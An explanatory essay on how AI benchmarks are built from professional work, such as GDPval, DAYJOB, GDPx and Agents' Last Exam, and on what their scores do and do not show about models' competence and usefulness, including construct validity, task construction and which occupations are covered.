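# How AI benchmarks are built from professional work, and what their scores do and do not show

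## What a benchmark built from professional work is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, buyers consult them when choosing one, and researchers and policymakers treat them as a record of how fast the technology is advancing. Until about 2025, the best-known benchmarks for large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) consisted mostly of exam questions. Many prominent benchmarks since then use tasks from people's jobs, such as preparing a tax workbook or writing a legal memo. A benchmark of this kind is a *work benchmark*, and the finished work a task calls for is its *deliverable*.

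A deliverable usually takes many steps to produce, so these benchmarks often test an *agent*, a language model that works in many steps with tools such as files, a browser and a command line. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of models, is a typical example. The agent receives a business assignment, a large store of source files (Slack exports, spreadsheets, interview transcripts, board papers) and a tool that runs commands and code on an isolated computer with no internet access. It may take up to 500 turns, and it finishes by submitting files under the exact names given in the assignment. The *harness* is the software that surrounds the model in a test, together with its tools, instructions, time limits and number of attempts.

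A model's score depends a good deal on the rule that testers use to grade its work. Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through 657 office workflows in simulated business applications, and the model scored 68.5%. That figure is the average share of objectives that the model met in each workflow, with a workflow counted as zero if the model broke a prohibition. In the same run, Astra met every objective and broke no prohibition in 41.6% of the workflows.

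### An exam question and a piece of work

Law shows the contrast between the two kinds of test. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) includes a question like those on the American bar exam. An encyclopedia salesman ignores a sign warning salesmen away, drives up a hermit's driveway, and sets off an explosive charge buried there. The model must decide whether he can recover damages from the hermit for his injuries by picking one of four answers, one of which is that he cannot, because he ignored the sign. The question's writer has already selected the facts that matter and narrowed the possible responses to four.

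Harvey, a company that sells AI software to lawyers, publishes a work benchmark whose tasks range from drafting a first agreement, based on a client's emails, memos and policies, to responding to the other side's changes. *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes a task in which the two parties have already negotiated a services agreement for several rounds. The other side has just sent back a marked-up version with new demands, such as a 50% fee for early termination, a right to terminate after a single month of poor service, and a move to Delaware law. The agent has the earlier versions, the emails in which the parties recorded their concessions, and the client's playbook, which sets out the terms its staff may accept.

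From these files the agent has to work out that the parties now agree on the general cap on indemnities, that the credits for poor service are still negotiable, that the one-month termination right is unacceptable, and that the choice of law has to go to someone with more authority. It must then put these conclusions into a marked-up contract for the other side and a private list of issues for the client's team. The instructions give little help. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) explains that instructions across the wider benchmark average fifty words because the company wrote them as a partner would brief an associate.

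A model could know the law on booby traps perfectly and still miss the email in which its client conceded a point last month. Many contracts lawyers would catch the email, though they may remember little about booby traps from law school. The contract task also takes more work to mark. A program can mark the salesman question by comparing one letter with a key, but marking the contract requires a *rubric*, a list of criteria that an expert has usually written for that one task, and a grader who can apply it.

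### How testing moved from exams to work

Exams came first largely because they are easier to mark. Hendrycks and colleagues considered tests in which models write freely, but chose multiple choice because it is simple to score and free writing is notoriously hard to evaluate. For their benchmark, MMLU, students collected 15,908 questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. MMLU was hard at the time. The largest version of GPT-3 scored 43.9%, while guessing yields 25% and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 89.8%.

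By January 2025 the leading models were above 90%. When top scores are that high, a benchmark no longer separates one good model from another, a condition known as *saturation*. The field first responded by writing harder exams. GPQA, from 2023, consists of graduate-level science questions meant to be unanswerable by web search. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) drew on nearly 1,000 specialists for its questions. The organisers tested the questions on leading models and discarded any the models got right. OpenAI's o1 scored only 8.0% on the final set of 2,500 questions, some of which had disputed answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's institute for human-centred AI, the best models then gained 30 percentage points on the exam in a single year. They had also reached or approached the human baseline on GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA's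 questions.

In February 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented a test made of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelancing site Upwork. The jobs were worth $1 million in real payments and ranged from $50 bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. Models at the time failed most of them. In May, OpenAI released HealthBench, which has 5,000 realistic conversations about health, each with a physician's rubric. Later that year, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, which professionals had built from their own work. On 220 of those tasks, experts compared unlabelled deliverables from models and from human professionals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a *win-or-tie rate* of 47.6%, meaning that the experts judged its work at least as good as the human's in that share of comparisons.

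Rankings have also shifted toward professional work. Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one Intelligence Index. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported, it removed three widely used benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 4 September, it dropped GPQA Diamond, which it considered saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and a test of reasoning over long professional documents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In version 5.0.1 of the index, knowledge work makes up 25% of the weight, while a selection of 1,000 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* still makes up 10%.

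Saturation doesn't fully explain the move away from exams. A harder exam also addresses saturation, at least for a while, and benchmarks built from real work saturate too. Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, where models repair faults in real software projects, rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. The better reason for moving away from exams is what a high score would show. *Humanity's Last Exam* states that high accuracy would demonstrate expert performance on closed-ended questions but would not by itself suggest an ability to do research. Patwardhan and colleagues hoped that testing models directly on valuable work would give earlier notice of their economic effects than adoption and growth figures, which lag by years.

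### Construct validity

The problem with exams is one of *construct validity*, psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl developed the idea in the 1950s for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, gives the example of LinkedIn's puzzle games, which tell quick players that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. The game accurately measures how fast someone solves a sudoku, but that is not a measure of their general intelligence.

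To judge whether a test measures the trait it is meant to measure, psychologists check whether its content covers all the important parts of the trait, whether its scores rise and fall with those of other tests of the same trait, and whether its scores predict what people later do outside the test. Consistent scores are weaker evidence, because a test can return the same score every time and still leave out half of what it should cover. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes this point about AI benchmarks.

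A professional exam can be valid for people but not for models. A medical licensing exam is a sensible filter for human candidates, who have years of supervised practice that the exam doesn't try to measure and that a model lacks. In *Position*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues compared popular medical benchmarks, many of them made of licensing questions, with data from real clinical care and found significant gaps in construct validity. Even small exam conventions can make scores misleading. The AIME, an American mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and a model's success there is a poor guide to how it will handle awkward numbers.

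*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review so far of how common such weaknesses are. It began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them, and what the paper concluded.

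Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined the ability they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of words like "harmlessness" tend to be. So roughly three benchmarks in five had either a contested definition or none. Human exams and other existing sources supplied tasks for 38.2%. (The review also gives 38.2% as the share for exams and earlier benchmarks together, but it puts reuse of earlier benchmarks alone at 42.6%, so the exact share is unclear.) Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compared models, so in most of these papers a reader cannot tell a real lead from chance. And 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

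These are judgements by individual reviewers. The team had 46 of the papers coded twice and found moderate agreement, with an average kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The choice of papers is a more important limit here. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including many work benchmarks. Fewer than 10% of the tests it covered used complete real-world tasks. Work benchmarks address that weakness directly, but the review cannot show whether they do better on definitions and statistics.

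### From a score to usefulness

Suppose a model passes 70 of 100 contract tasks. One reader concludes that it can do similar tasks under similar conditions, a claim about *success on the tasks*. Another concludes that it is good at contract work, a claim about *competence in the profession*. A third, the head of a legal department, concludes that the department would be better off handing contracts to the model, a claim about *usefulness* to someone who relies on the result.

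Benchmark publishers make claims of all these kinds. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's claim that models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark", which stays close to the tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues went a step further and found that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their deliverables. Grupen and colleagues are concerned with usefulness, since they want law firms to use Harvey's benchmark to measure the return on their AI spending.

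More competent work is not always more useful. A mediocre draft that arrives in two minutes and takes twenty minutes to fix may be much more useful than a brilliant one that takes a colleague all day to check.

So we cannot call a benchmark valid or invalid until we know which claim its score is meant to support. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this idea to machine learning, building on the work of Michael Kane, a theorist of educational testing who holds that validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score, not to the test. Kane writes out the steps that lead from the score to the conclusion, then looks for evidence for each. The inference from "this model scored well" to "people who rely on it for this work will be better off" rests on six premises.

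1. The tasks represent the work. A benchmark's *coverage* is the share of the work named in a claim that its tasks sample. Contract tasks tell a reader about legal work in general only so far as the rest of a lawyer's job resembles contracts.
2. The setting resembles the workplace. The *tested setting* consists of the materials, tools, role and instructions under which the model works. A lawyer who is puzzled by a clause can ring the client.
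3. The grading tracks quality. The contracts that pass are the ones a careful supervising lawyer would accept, and the ones that fail are those the lawyer would send back.
4. The number means what readers take it to mean. "70%" might be the share of contracts that were right in every respect, or the average share of criteria that each contract met.
5. The score reflects ability and not some artefact. If the test contracts or their answers were in the model's training data, a fault known as *contamination*, the model may be repeating what it has already seen.
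6. A passed task saves someone time or money, after allowing for the time that people spend on instructing the model, checking its work and putting right whatever the check missed.

The claim that a model succeeds on the tasks depends only on the premises about grading, the number and artefacts. The claim that it is competent in the profession also depends on the premises about coverage and a realistic setting. Only the claim that it is useful depends on the premise about saving time or money.

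A false premise can also make a score understate what a model can do. An agent that cannot ask the client questions may fail on a contract it would have got right in an office, and a strict rubric may fail a draft over one omission that a lawyer could fix in five minutes. The premises can also be partly true, so doubt about one of them more often narrows a conclusion than invalidates it. For example, a score may justify saying that a model can mark up a commercial contract when the file is complete, even if it does not justify saying that the model does legal work. A score's *supported claim* is the strongest statement about a model's work that the score justifies, given the tasks, the setting and the grading.

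## How professionals' work is turned into test tasks

How well a benchmark represents a job depends partly on how its makers turned the job into tasks. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations, is a good example to follow from start to finish, because Patwardhan and colleagues describe each step in detail and makers of later benchmarks often define their methods by contrast with it. More than a year after GDPval's release, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) still called it the most popular general-purpose benchmark in announcements of new models.

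### From recruitment to finished task

OpenAI recruited people with at least four years' experience in an occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management. Candidates had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than 10% of applicants contributed to the full set. The experts averaged 14 years' experience, and their past employers included Goldman Sachs, Massachusetts General Hospital, the US Department of Justice and Budget Rent a Car. The company also wanted variety within each occupation. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the example of lawyers from different practice areas and firms of different sizes.

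That variety is limited, because the roughly 30 tasks for each occupation may come from as few as five experts. The concierge tasks, for example, might draw on the careers of only five concierges.

Each task has two parts, a request and a deliverable. The model receives the request, often with reference files such as spreadsheets, drawings or recordings. The deliverable is the expert's own version of the work, which graders later compare with the model's. Experts matched each request to entries in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks each one involves, so that the requests for an occupation would cover a broad range of its work.

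OpenAI describes the deliverables as either existing pieces of work or similarly constructed ones. An expert could therefore write up a job much like those they had done before and produce a new deliverable for the benchmark.

Every task then went through review. An OpenAI model screened it for obvious problems, such as a mismatch with the stated occupation, missing files, or a request that looked like five minutes' work. Experts could overrule the model. A generalist checked that the task met the project's requirements, and a reviewer from the same occupation judged whether it was representative and whether a colleague could complete it from the materials provided. A third reviewer worked with the writer until the task was good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues report an average of five human reviews per task and a minimum of three. (OpenAI's announcement also gives the figure of five, but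 counts checks by models among them.)

OpenAI chose most of its GDPval reviewers from the task writers whose own tasks were consistently good. This is a sensible way to find people who can spot a bad task, but it also means writers and reviewers had learned the same idea of what a good task looks like.

Experts also rated the tasks on five-point scales. Across the full set, the average was 4.43 for representativeness and 3.20 for difficulty. A high representativeness rating shows that a professional recognised the task as part of the job, but not how much of the working week such tasks take up. At least one task with a representativeness rating of 1 remained in the final set after review.

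Patwardhan and colleagues give two different average completion times for the 220 public tasks. The first is 404 minutes (6.7 hours), based on the experts' own reports of how long the work took, which other reviewers checked. This matches the 7-hour average in their introduction, which doesn't name the set of tasks. The second, in their summary statistics, is 9.49 hours. Both figures cover the public tasks, so the difference does not come from comparing them with the full set, which averages 8.63 hours. The likeliest explanation is that the higher figure averages several experts' estimates for each task, since the researchers asked experts to rate completion time along with difficulty.

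The median describes a typical task better than either average does. It is 5 hours for the public tasks and 4 hours for the full set, where a few very long jobs, including one of 605 hours, pull the average up. OpenAI calculated each task's dollar value by multiplying its estimated time by the median hourly wage for the occupation. These values are skewed in the same way, with a median of $147 in the full set, an average of $391 and a maximum of about $32,000. The median wage is probably too low for people with this much experience, as the researchers acknowledge.

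### A stage plot for a touring band

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the public tasks, written for the audio and video technician occupation. The model has to act as a touring band's sound technician and draw a stage plot, a diagram the band sends ahead so that each venue's crew knows where everything goes.

The request is nearly 500 words long and describes five musicians. The two lead singers hear themselves through earpieces, but each also wants a wedge, a floor loudspeaker that faces the performer. The drummer also sings, does not use earpieces, and wants a wedge at about ten o'clock that plays both lead singers' voices. The guitarist wants a wedge that plays only guitar. The bassist wants a microphone for banter between songs. He or she also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, and each needs a DI box, a small device that connects an instrument to the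 sound system.

The model must use this to produce a one-page landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom. The PDF must include an icon for every amplifier, microphone, DI box, splitter, drum kit and wedge, with the musician's title beside each microphone and wedge. Numbered lists of inputs and outputs must go side by side at the top, and the wedges must be in counterclockwise order from stage right.

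The task is difficult partly because the request doesn't explain that stage right is the performers' right, which is on the left of this page. The order counterclockwise from there is bass, first singer, second singer, guitar and drums. A model that takes "right" to mean the right side of the page will draw the band as a mirror image, and a venue's crew using that drawing would run the cables to the wrong places.

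The request also puts the drum kit "center down stage", apparently by mistake. In theatre, "down stage" means at the front, nearest the audience, but drummers usually sit at the back, and here the two singers need the middle of the front line. A technician would probably assume a mistake or ask the band, while the model has to respond without clarification.

Artificial Analysis shows no reference file with this task, so whatever the technician knows about the band has to be in the request. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43% of the 220 public GDPval tasks have no reference files, and that the average is 1.19 per task. Other tasks depend on a file. The documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, includes one in which the model receives a spreadsheet and has to select an audit sample from it, mark the chosen rows in a particular column, and show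 on a separate tab how it calculated the sample size.

### Other ways to get tasks

GDPval's main results come from comparing a model's deliverable with the expert's. Grading each deliverable on its own requires a rubric, so benchmark makers who do this often collect one from the expert along with the request.

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) covers a single job, junior investment banker. The team worked with 502 current and former bankers and surveyed 322 professionals about what the work involves. For each of the 100 tasks, bankers supplied a request like those they receive from their seniors, the files, and a rubric averaging 150 criteria. The companies in the tasks are real, and the agent can look up their market data and official filings, so it has to deal with late reports and inconsistent accounting, as a banker does.

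*Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, describes a similar process on a larger scale, with 1,346 tasks in fields including law, medicine and education. Each expert could submit at most three requests, each with a reference answer. The limit kept a few prolific writers from dominating the set. A language model drafted the rubric from the request and the answer, and the expert or a colleague revised it.

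An expert who writes both the request and the rubric knows why the request matters and what would make the result useless, but may overlook the same thing in both. To address this, Lau and colleagues had several bankers agree on each rubric. ByteDance had a second expert in the field review every rubric, though a model's draft may still have shaped what both experts looked for.

In DAYJOB, Finley and colleagues at the data company Surge AI pair a brief message with a large folder of files for each of 130 tasks in healthcare and finance. One message asks only for "a brief document for this case for the upcoming M&M." (An M&M is a morbidity and mortality meeting, where doctors discuss what went wrong with a patient.) Requests average 49 words in the healthcare tasks and 81 in the finance tasks that are public, compared with 337 in GDPval's public tasks. The DAYJOB folders hold an average of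 20 and 26 files, respectively.

In one of the finance tasks, a colleague asks whether there is any reason not to send a new client's first fund reports today. The 13 files include a share price quoted in South African cents that someone has entered as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. The colleague does not mention prices. A GDPval-style version would probably tell the model to check the prices against the source screens, which would remove most of the difficulty. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) extends the method to tax, with 50 tasks containing 1,789 files in total.

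SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, took its tasks from other companies. Its *GDPx* lists 14 partners for 206 tasks in 11 fields. The partners include LatchBio for biology, Chakra for law and three companies for chip design. Kan and colleagues argue that current models are so strong that only specialists can write tasks that are hard for the right reasons rather than merely unfair.

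There is a good argument for involving specialists, but it does not establish that their tasks are typical. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they used partners to make the tasks "truly representative" of each field. Each field has an average of 19 tasks, so how well they represent it depends a good deal on which ones the partner chose.

### What counts as an expert

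All these benchmarks advertise their experts, but they use different evidence of expertise.

| Benchmark | What qualified the task writers | Evidence that someone can do the task |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues | At least 4 years' experience, an interview and a quiz | The expert's own deliverable, and a check by a reviewer from the occupation |
| XpertBench, *Xpertbench* | At least 3 years' experience, an exam in the field and a trial task | The expert's reference answer |
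| BankerToolBench, Lau and colleagues | At least 2 years in investment banking, an assessment and training in writing rubrics | Bankers completed every task, in 5 hours on average and up to 21 |
| DAYJOB, Finley and colleagues | Firsthand experience of the work | Reviewers checked that the files were sufficient |

Years of service are easy to check but hard to compare, because different tasks call for different experience. Two years may be enough for BankerToolBench, even though GDPval's average is 14, because BankerToolBench tests junior bankers' work and someone two years into the job has probably built a financial model recently. A law partner with 15 years' experience has a better idea than a junior lawyer of what a client will accept, but may not have drafted a contract from scratch for a decade.

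Having worked for a well-known employer is weaker evidence that someone can write a fair test. It shows only that they once passed a demanding selection process, perhaps for a different kind of work. ByteDance's trial task was a closer measure of that skill, because candidates had to write a task under the project's own instructions and a senior specialist in the field reviewed it.

Peer review catches mistakes that another professional would notice when reading a task, but some faults become obvious only when someone does the work, such as a missing file of last year's figures or two instructions that cannot both be followed. Bankers completed every task in BankerToolBench, so they could find such faults. This also makes its completion times more reliable than DAYJOB's healthcare times, which are the task writers' own estimates, chosen from eight ranges, with anything above 40 hours counted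 as 40.

It is less clear whether someone else could complete GDPval's tasks from the request alone. Each task has a deliverable made by a human expert, but if the expert made it before writing the request, it does not settle the question. The reviewer from the same occupation had to judge that by reading the task.

### What is lost in the rewriting

Suppose the stage plot came from a real tour. The technician would have learned at rehearsals that the bassist likes to chat to the audience, and that the singers want wedges even though they have earpieces. Perhaps the first draft left out the accordion, and the bassist complained. By the time the technician writes the job up as a test, they know which facts matter. They put those in the request, with a separate line for the accordion, and leave out the rest. The model does only the work that remains after someone has found out what is needed.

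OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval tasks leave out parts of professional work. In its example, a lawyer might have to talk to a client before deciding that a legal brief is the right approach. A GDPval task starts after that decision and ends with the first version, before the client has seen it. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people.

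Makers accept these losses for practical reasons, most obviously privacy. A hospital cannot publish a patient's chart, and a law firm cannot publish its client's negotiating position. OpenAI removed details from its public tasks that could identify the experts, and private individuals in those tasks have fictitious names. Lau and colleagues avoided part of the problem by using companies whose accounts are already public, but nurses and divorce lawyers have no equivalent public records to draw on.

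A benchmark also has to be repeatable. If one model gets a helpful client and another a busy one, the difference in their scores may reflect the clients more than the models. So the makers write the client's answers into the request or the files, and every model starts with the same information. DAYJOB even tells the agent not to ask for clarification.

Grading is also slow. Even with GDPval's well-defined tasks, experts took more than an hour on average to make each comparison. A job with no clear end, or one whose success depends on taste, would take longer to grade and produce more disagreement. *Xpertbench* reports that its panel kept only tasks with clearly definable success criteria and excluded those that relied on subjective preference. This makes the scores easier to defend, but it leaves out questions on which good judges differ, which professionals are often paid to answer.

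On balance, the rewriting probably makes scores overstate a model's usefulness, because the expert has already found out things for the model that somebody at work would still have to find out. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did worse when they removed some of this help from the requests. The rewriting can also make scores understate a model's usefulness, because a real technician would have last year's stage plot to adapt and could call the drummer to ask about that "down stage".

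How much help a task's instructions should give is debatable. Expert graders rated 89% of GDPval's public tasks as well specified, meaning the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. Bankers who looked at GDPval for Lau and colleagues thought its tasks were oversimplified, although they were helping to build a rival benchmark and GDPval does not cover investment banking as such. Both groups may be right about the work they have in mind. A colleague who already knows the case, the template and the boss needs much shorter instructions than a freelancer who has never met the client.

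DAYJOB is closer to the colleague's situation, but the mess in its files is partly artificial. Finley and colleagues deliberately include irrelevant files, and their reviewers confirm that each folder contains enough to solve the task. An agent that keeps looking will therefore find what it needs, while a fund administrator opening a new client's files may not.

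## Which work is chosen and which is missing

According to *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents built for work, a work benchmark's scope depends on how its makers construct the tasks and which domains they cover. OpenAI chose GDPval's domains by a rule based on public statistics, so a reader can follow what each step of the rule removed.

### How GDPval arrived at 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the sectors that contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. The nine that qualified were real estate (13.8%), government (11.3%), manufacturing (10.0%), professional, scientific and technical services (8.1%), health care and social assistance (7.6%), finance and insurance (7.4%), retail (6.3%), wholesale (5.8%) and information (5.4%). Together they produce 75.7% of GDP. This cutoff excluded construction, transport, education, farming, mining, utilities,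 and hotels and restaurants.

OpenAI then placed each occupation in the sector that employs most of its workers, so concierges count as real estate and private detectives as retail. The benchmark has no schoolteachers because this rule puts them in education, a sector OpenAI had already excluded.

OpenAI then tested whether each occupation was "predominantly digital". It had its model GPT-4o label each task that O*NET lists for the occupation as digital or non-digital. It weighted each task by O*NET's ratings for frequency (out of 7), importance (out of 5) and relevance (out of 100), dividing each rating by its maximum and averaging the three results. For example, a task rated 3.5 for frequency, 4 for importance and 80 for relevance gets a weight of 0.7, the average of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. An occupation passed if its digital tasks had at least 60% of the total weight.

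The digital test removed much of the work in retail. GDPval includes only four retail occupations, and one of them is private detectives and investigators, who together earn $2.39 billion a year. Cashiers and shop assistants earn far more than that in total, so they must have failed the test.

A threshold also treats similar jobs very differently. An occupation whose tasks are 55% digital is excluded entirely, including the digital tasks a model might do well. One at 65% is included, but GDPval tests only its computer work. Registered nurses are included, for example, and a high score on their tasks would be no evidence that a model could help anyone put in a drip. OpenAI checked its digital measure against an established framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, and found that occupations it rated as more digital involve more non-routine thinking and less manual work. This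 supports the measure across the whole labour market, but it is weaker support for how the measure classifies any one occupation near the threshold.

Finally, OpenAI took the five remaining occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. Retail had only four left, so the total is 44 rather than 45. Total wages depend on both how many people do a job and how much each earns, so customer service representatives, at $124 billion, rank well above personal financial advisers, at $43 billion.

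Taking five occupations from each sector sets a different wage cutoff in each. The fifth occupation in professional services was project management specialists, who earn $109 billion in total, while the fifth in real estate was concierges, who earn $1.8 billion. An occupation in professional services could therefore have fifty times the concierges' total wages and still be left out.

Real estate also shows that a sector's contribution to GDP is only loosely related to the amount of work done in it. It contributes the most of the nine sectors, partly because GDP includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they rented their own homes. But workers in its five occupations earn only about $62 billion a year, roughly 2% of the $3 trillion earned across all 44 occupations.

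### Representing the economy or tracking the frontier

SemiAnalysis chose the work in GDPx on the expectation that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where the strongest models earn a high return, not from the economy as a whole. Kan and colleagues therefore consider it a mistake to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or from an occupational database.

Their 11 domains are chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, quantitative trading, law, recursive self-improvement (using AI to improve AI) and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). They deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. Government and real estate together produce a quarter of US GDP, according to GDPval's figures.

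There is a good case for choosing difficult tasks if the aim is to compare the best models, which soon score near the maximum on easy ones. Kan and colleagues argue that many tasks already do not justify the price of a model like Claude Fable 5.2. The harder domains they chose leave room for scores to rise. The top GDPx score rose from 12% at the launch in early November 2026 to 19.3% by 26 November, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released new models.

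The list's weakness is that it depends on a forecast. GDPx has no insurance tasks, so if insurers turn out to be among AI's biggest customers, it won't help explain why. Patwardhan and colleagues had the opposite aim of covering areas where adoption is only beginning, and data on how people use AI helped them do so.

Revenue is also a poor guide to how AI affects workers. Suppose a cheap model can do most of what order clerks do. The companies selling it might earn little, because the work is easy and competition keeps the price down, while many clerks lose their jobs. A labour ministry would want a benchmark that includes order clerks, as GDPval does. An engineering firm choosing between two expensive models for chip design would learn more from GDPx.

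A benchmark that represents the economy helps show how much ordinary work models can do, while one that tracks the frontier helps show which model is strongest at difficult, valuable work. GDPval covers ordinary work only partly, because it leaves out a quarter of GDP and every occupation that is mostly physical. How well GDPx represents valuable work depends on how well its makers judged where the value will be.

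The choice of which work to test may affect progress as well as measurement. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agents' Last Exam* that progress in a field tends to speed up once the field has a widely used test with checkable answers. Their example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that sped up progress in computer vision. If they are right, AI may improve more slowly at work that benchmarks leave out. This effect is hard to separate from its reverse, though, because researchers also tend to build tests in fields where progress already looks possible.

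### Agents' Last Exam and other ways to choose

Sun and colleagues tried to cover the digital economy without ranking its parts by GDP or wages. They started with the government's classification of occupations, grouped those that use software in similar ways, and excluded sectors whose main work is not digital. This gave them 55 subfields in 13 industry groups. In June 2026 their benchmark had 1,490 task instances, 323 of which still needed a final quality check.

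An instance is one case that an agent can run, and several instances can come from the same piece of work. One manufacturing workflow has 18 instances, which differ in the workpiece and the correct result but share a scoring program. The benchmark's 1,490 instances therefore cover fewer than 1,490 different pieces of work.

The tasks come from projects that experts had already finished, often over days or weeks. Engineers turn each project into a test on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use, and other experts check the reference answer. Most tasks require an agent to use both typed commands and graphical programs. Scoring often starts with a condition the agent must meet to get any credit. In a machining task, for instance, a cutting path that would make the tool hit something gets zero, however accurate the rest is.

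Sun and colleagues include only work whose results they can check. They reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objective target. They prefer asking the agent to reproduce an existing role-playing game, since a program can compare the copy with the original. Copying a game still takes skill with the software, but the agent no longer has to decide what would make a good game, which is much of a game designer's job.

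Agents' Last Exam covers many industries and still left leading models plenty of room to improve. In June, the best combination of model and harness, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, earned full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks and on none in the hardest group. This weakens Kan and colleagues' case for choosing between representing many industries and being hard enough to compare leading models.

The 130 tasks in *JobBench* (2026) come from 35 occupations in which workers are keen to delegate work and economic exposure to AI is high. This selection suits an employer who wants to know which chores staff would gladly give up. It is less suitable for estimating how many jobs AI might replace, because people may be least willing to delegate the work they are paid most for.

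Some work is missing because testing an experimental agent on it would be unsafe. *OccuBench* (2026) uses language models to simulate such work, and its 100 scenarios include nuclear safety, drug screening and emergency coordination. Simulation makes these jobs testable, but the results depend on how faithfully the simulating model can imitate something like a reactor's control system.

OccuBench also selects by difficulty. It removed cases that models always or never solved, then used the difficulty level with the lowest success rate for each task. GDPx also favours tasks that strong models fail. Choosing hard tasks is sensible for comparing models, but it removes the routine work that they already do well, so the scores understate how much of a job a model could do. A model that solves 12% of a set of very hard legal problems may still handle most of a firm's standard confidentiality agreements.

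### Mapping benchmarks onto the labour market

To find missing work, Sun and colleagues matched the categories in 16 earlier benchmarks to their own 55 subfields, with help from a language model. GDPval included work from 16 subfields, the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, from 14, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, from 5. Thirteen subfields appeared in none of the 16 benchmarks.

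Agents' Last Exam covers all 55 fields on its map, but it drew the map first and then commissioned tasks to fill it. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, covers 26 of the fields, more than any work benchmark on the map except Agents' Last Exam. A benchmark can therefore cover many fields without testing the work people do in them.

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* is much more detailed. It compares 29 benchmarks with the 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks in O*NET. Mercor has a commercial interest in the result because it sells expert data and evaluation to AI developers and other companies. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), describes the same network of experts serving both groups of customers. Showing many gaps in existing benchmarks helps Mercor promote these services, and some of the 29 benchmarks are its own. But Mercor explains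 its method, so readers can judge the numbers themselves.

Mercor used a language model to tag each benchmark prompt with every occupational task it seemed to match. A task counted as covered if at least five prompts matched it. By this rule, the benchmarks covered 924 of the 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%. Only 208 of the 923 occupations had any covered tasks. Those 208 averaged between four and five covered tasks each, while a typical occupation has about 20 tasks in total.

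The benchmarks covered 29 of 36 computer and mathematical occupations and 5 of 7 legal ones, but only 21 of 51 in office and administrative support, 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners, and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. They covered no occupations in six of the 22 job families. Tasks in occupations with large total wages were more likely to be covered. For example, lawyers' tasks are well covered, but those of legal secretaries and court clerks are barely covered, even though their work is about as exposed to AI.

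Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks barely cover or don't cover at all. That figure includes roofing, surgery and other work that nobody expects a language model to do alone, so it does not mean that benchmarks miss 90% of the work that models could do. The hours are also estimates from a language model.

The choice of benchmarks probably makes coverage look too low. Mercor left out question-and-answer tests and benchmarks that leading models had already saturated. It also left out benchmarks with fewer than 25 public tasks, unless they were its own, and limited the number of benchmarks in each job family, which reduces the count most in software engineering. Mercor calls the results provisional and warns that an incomplete list biases them downwards.

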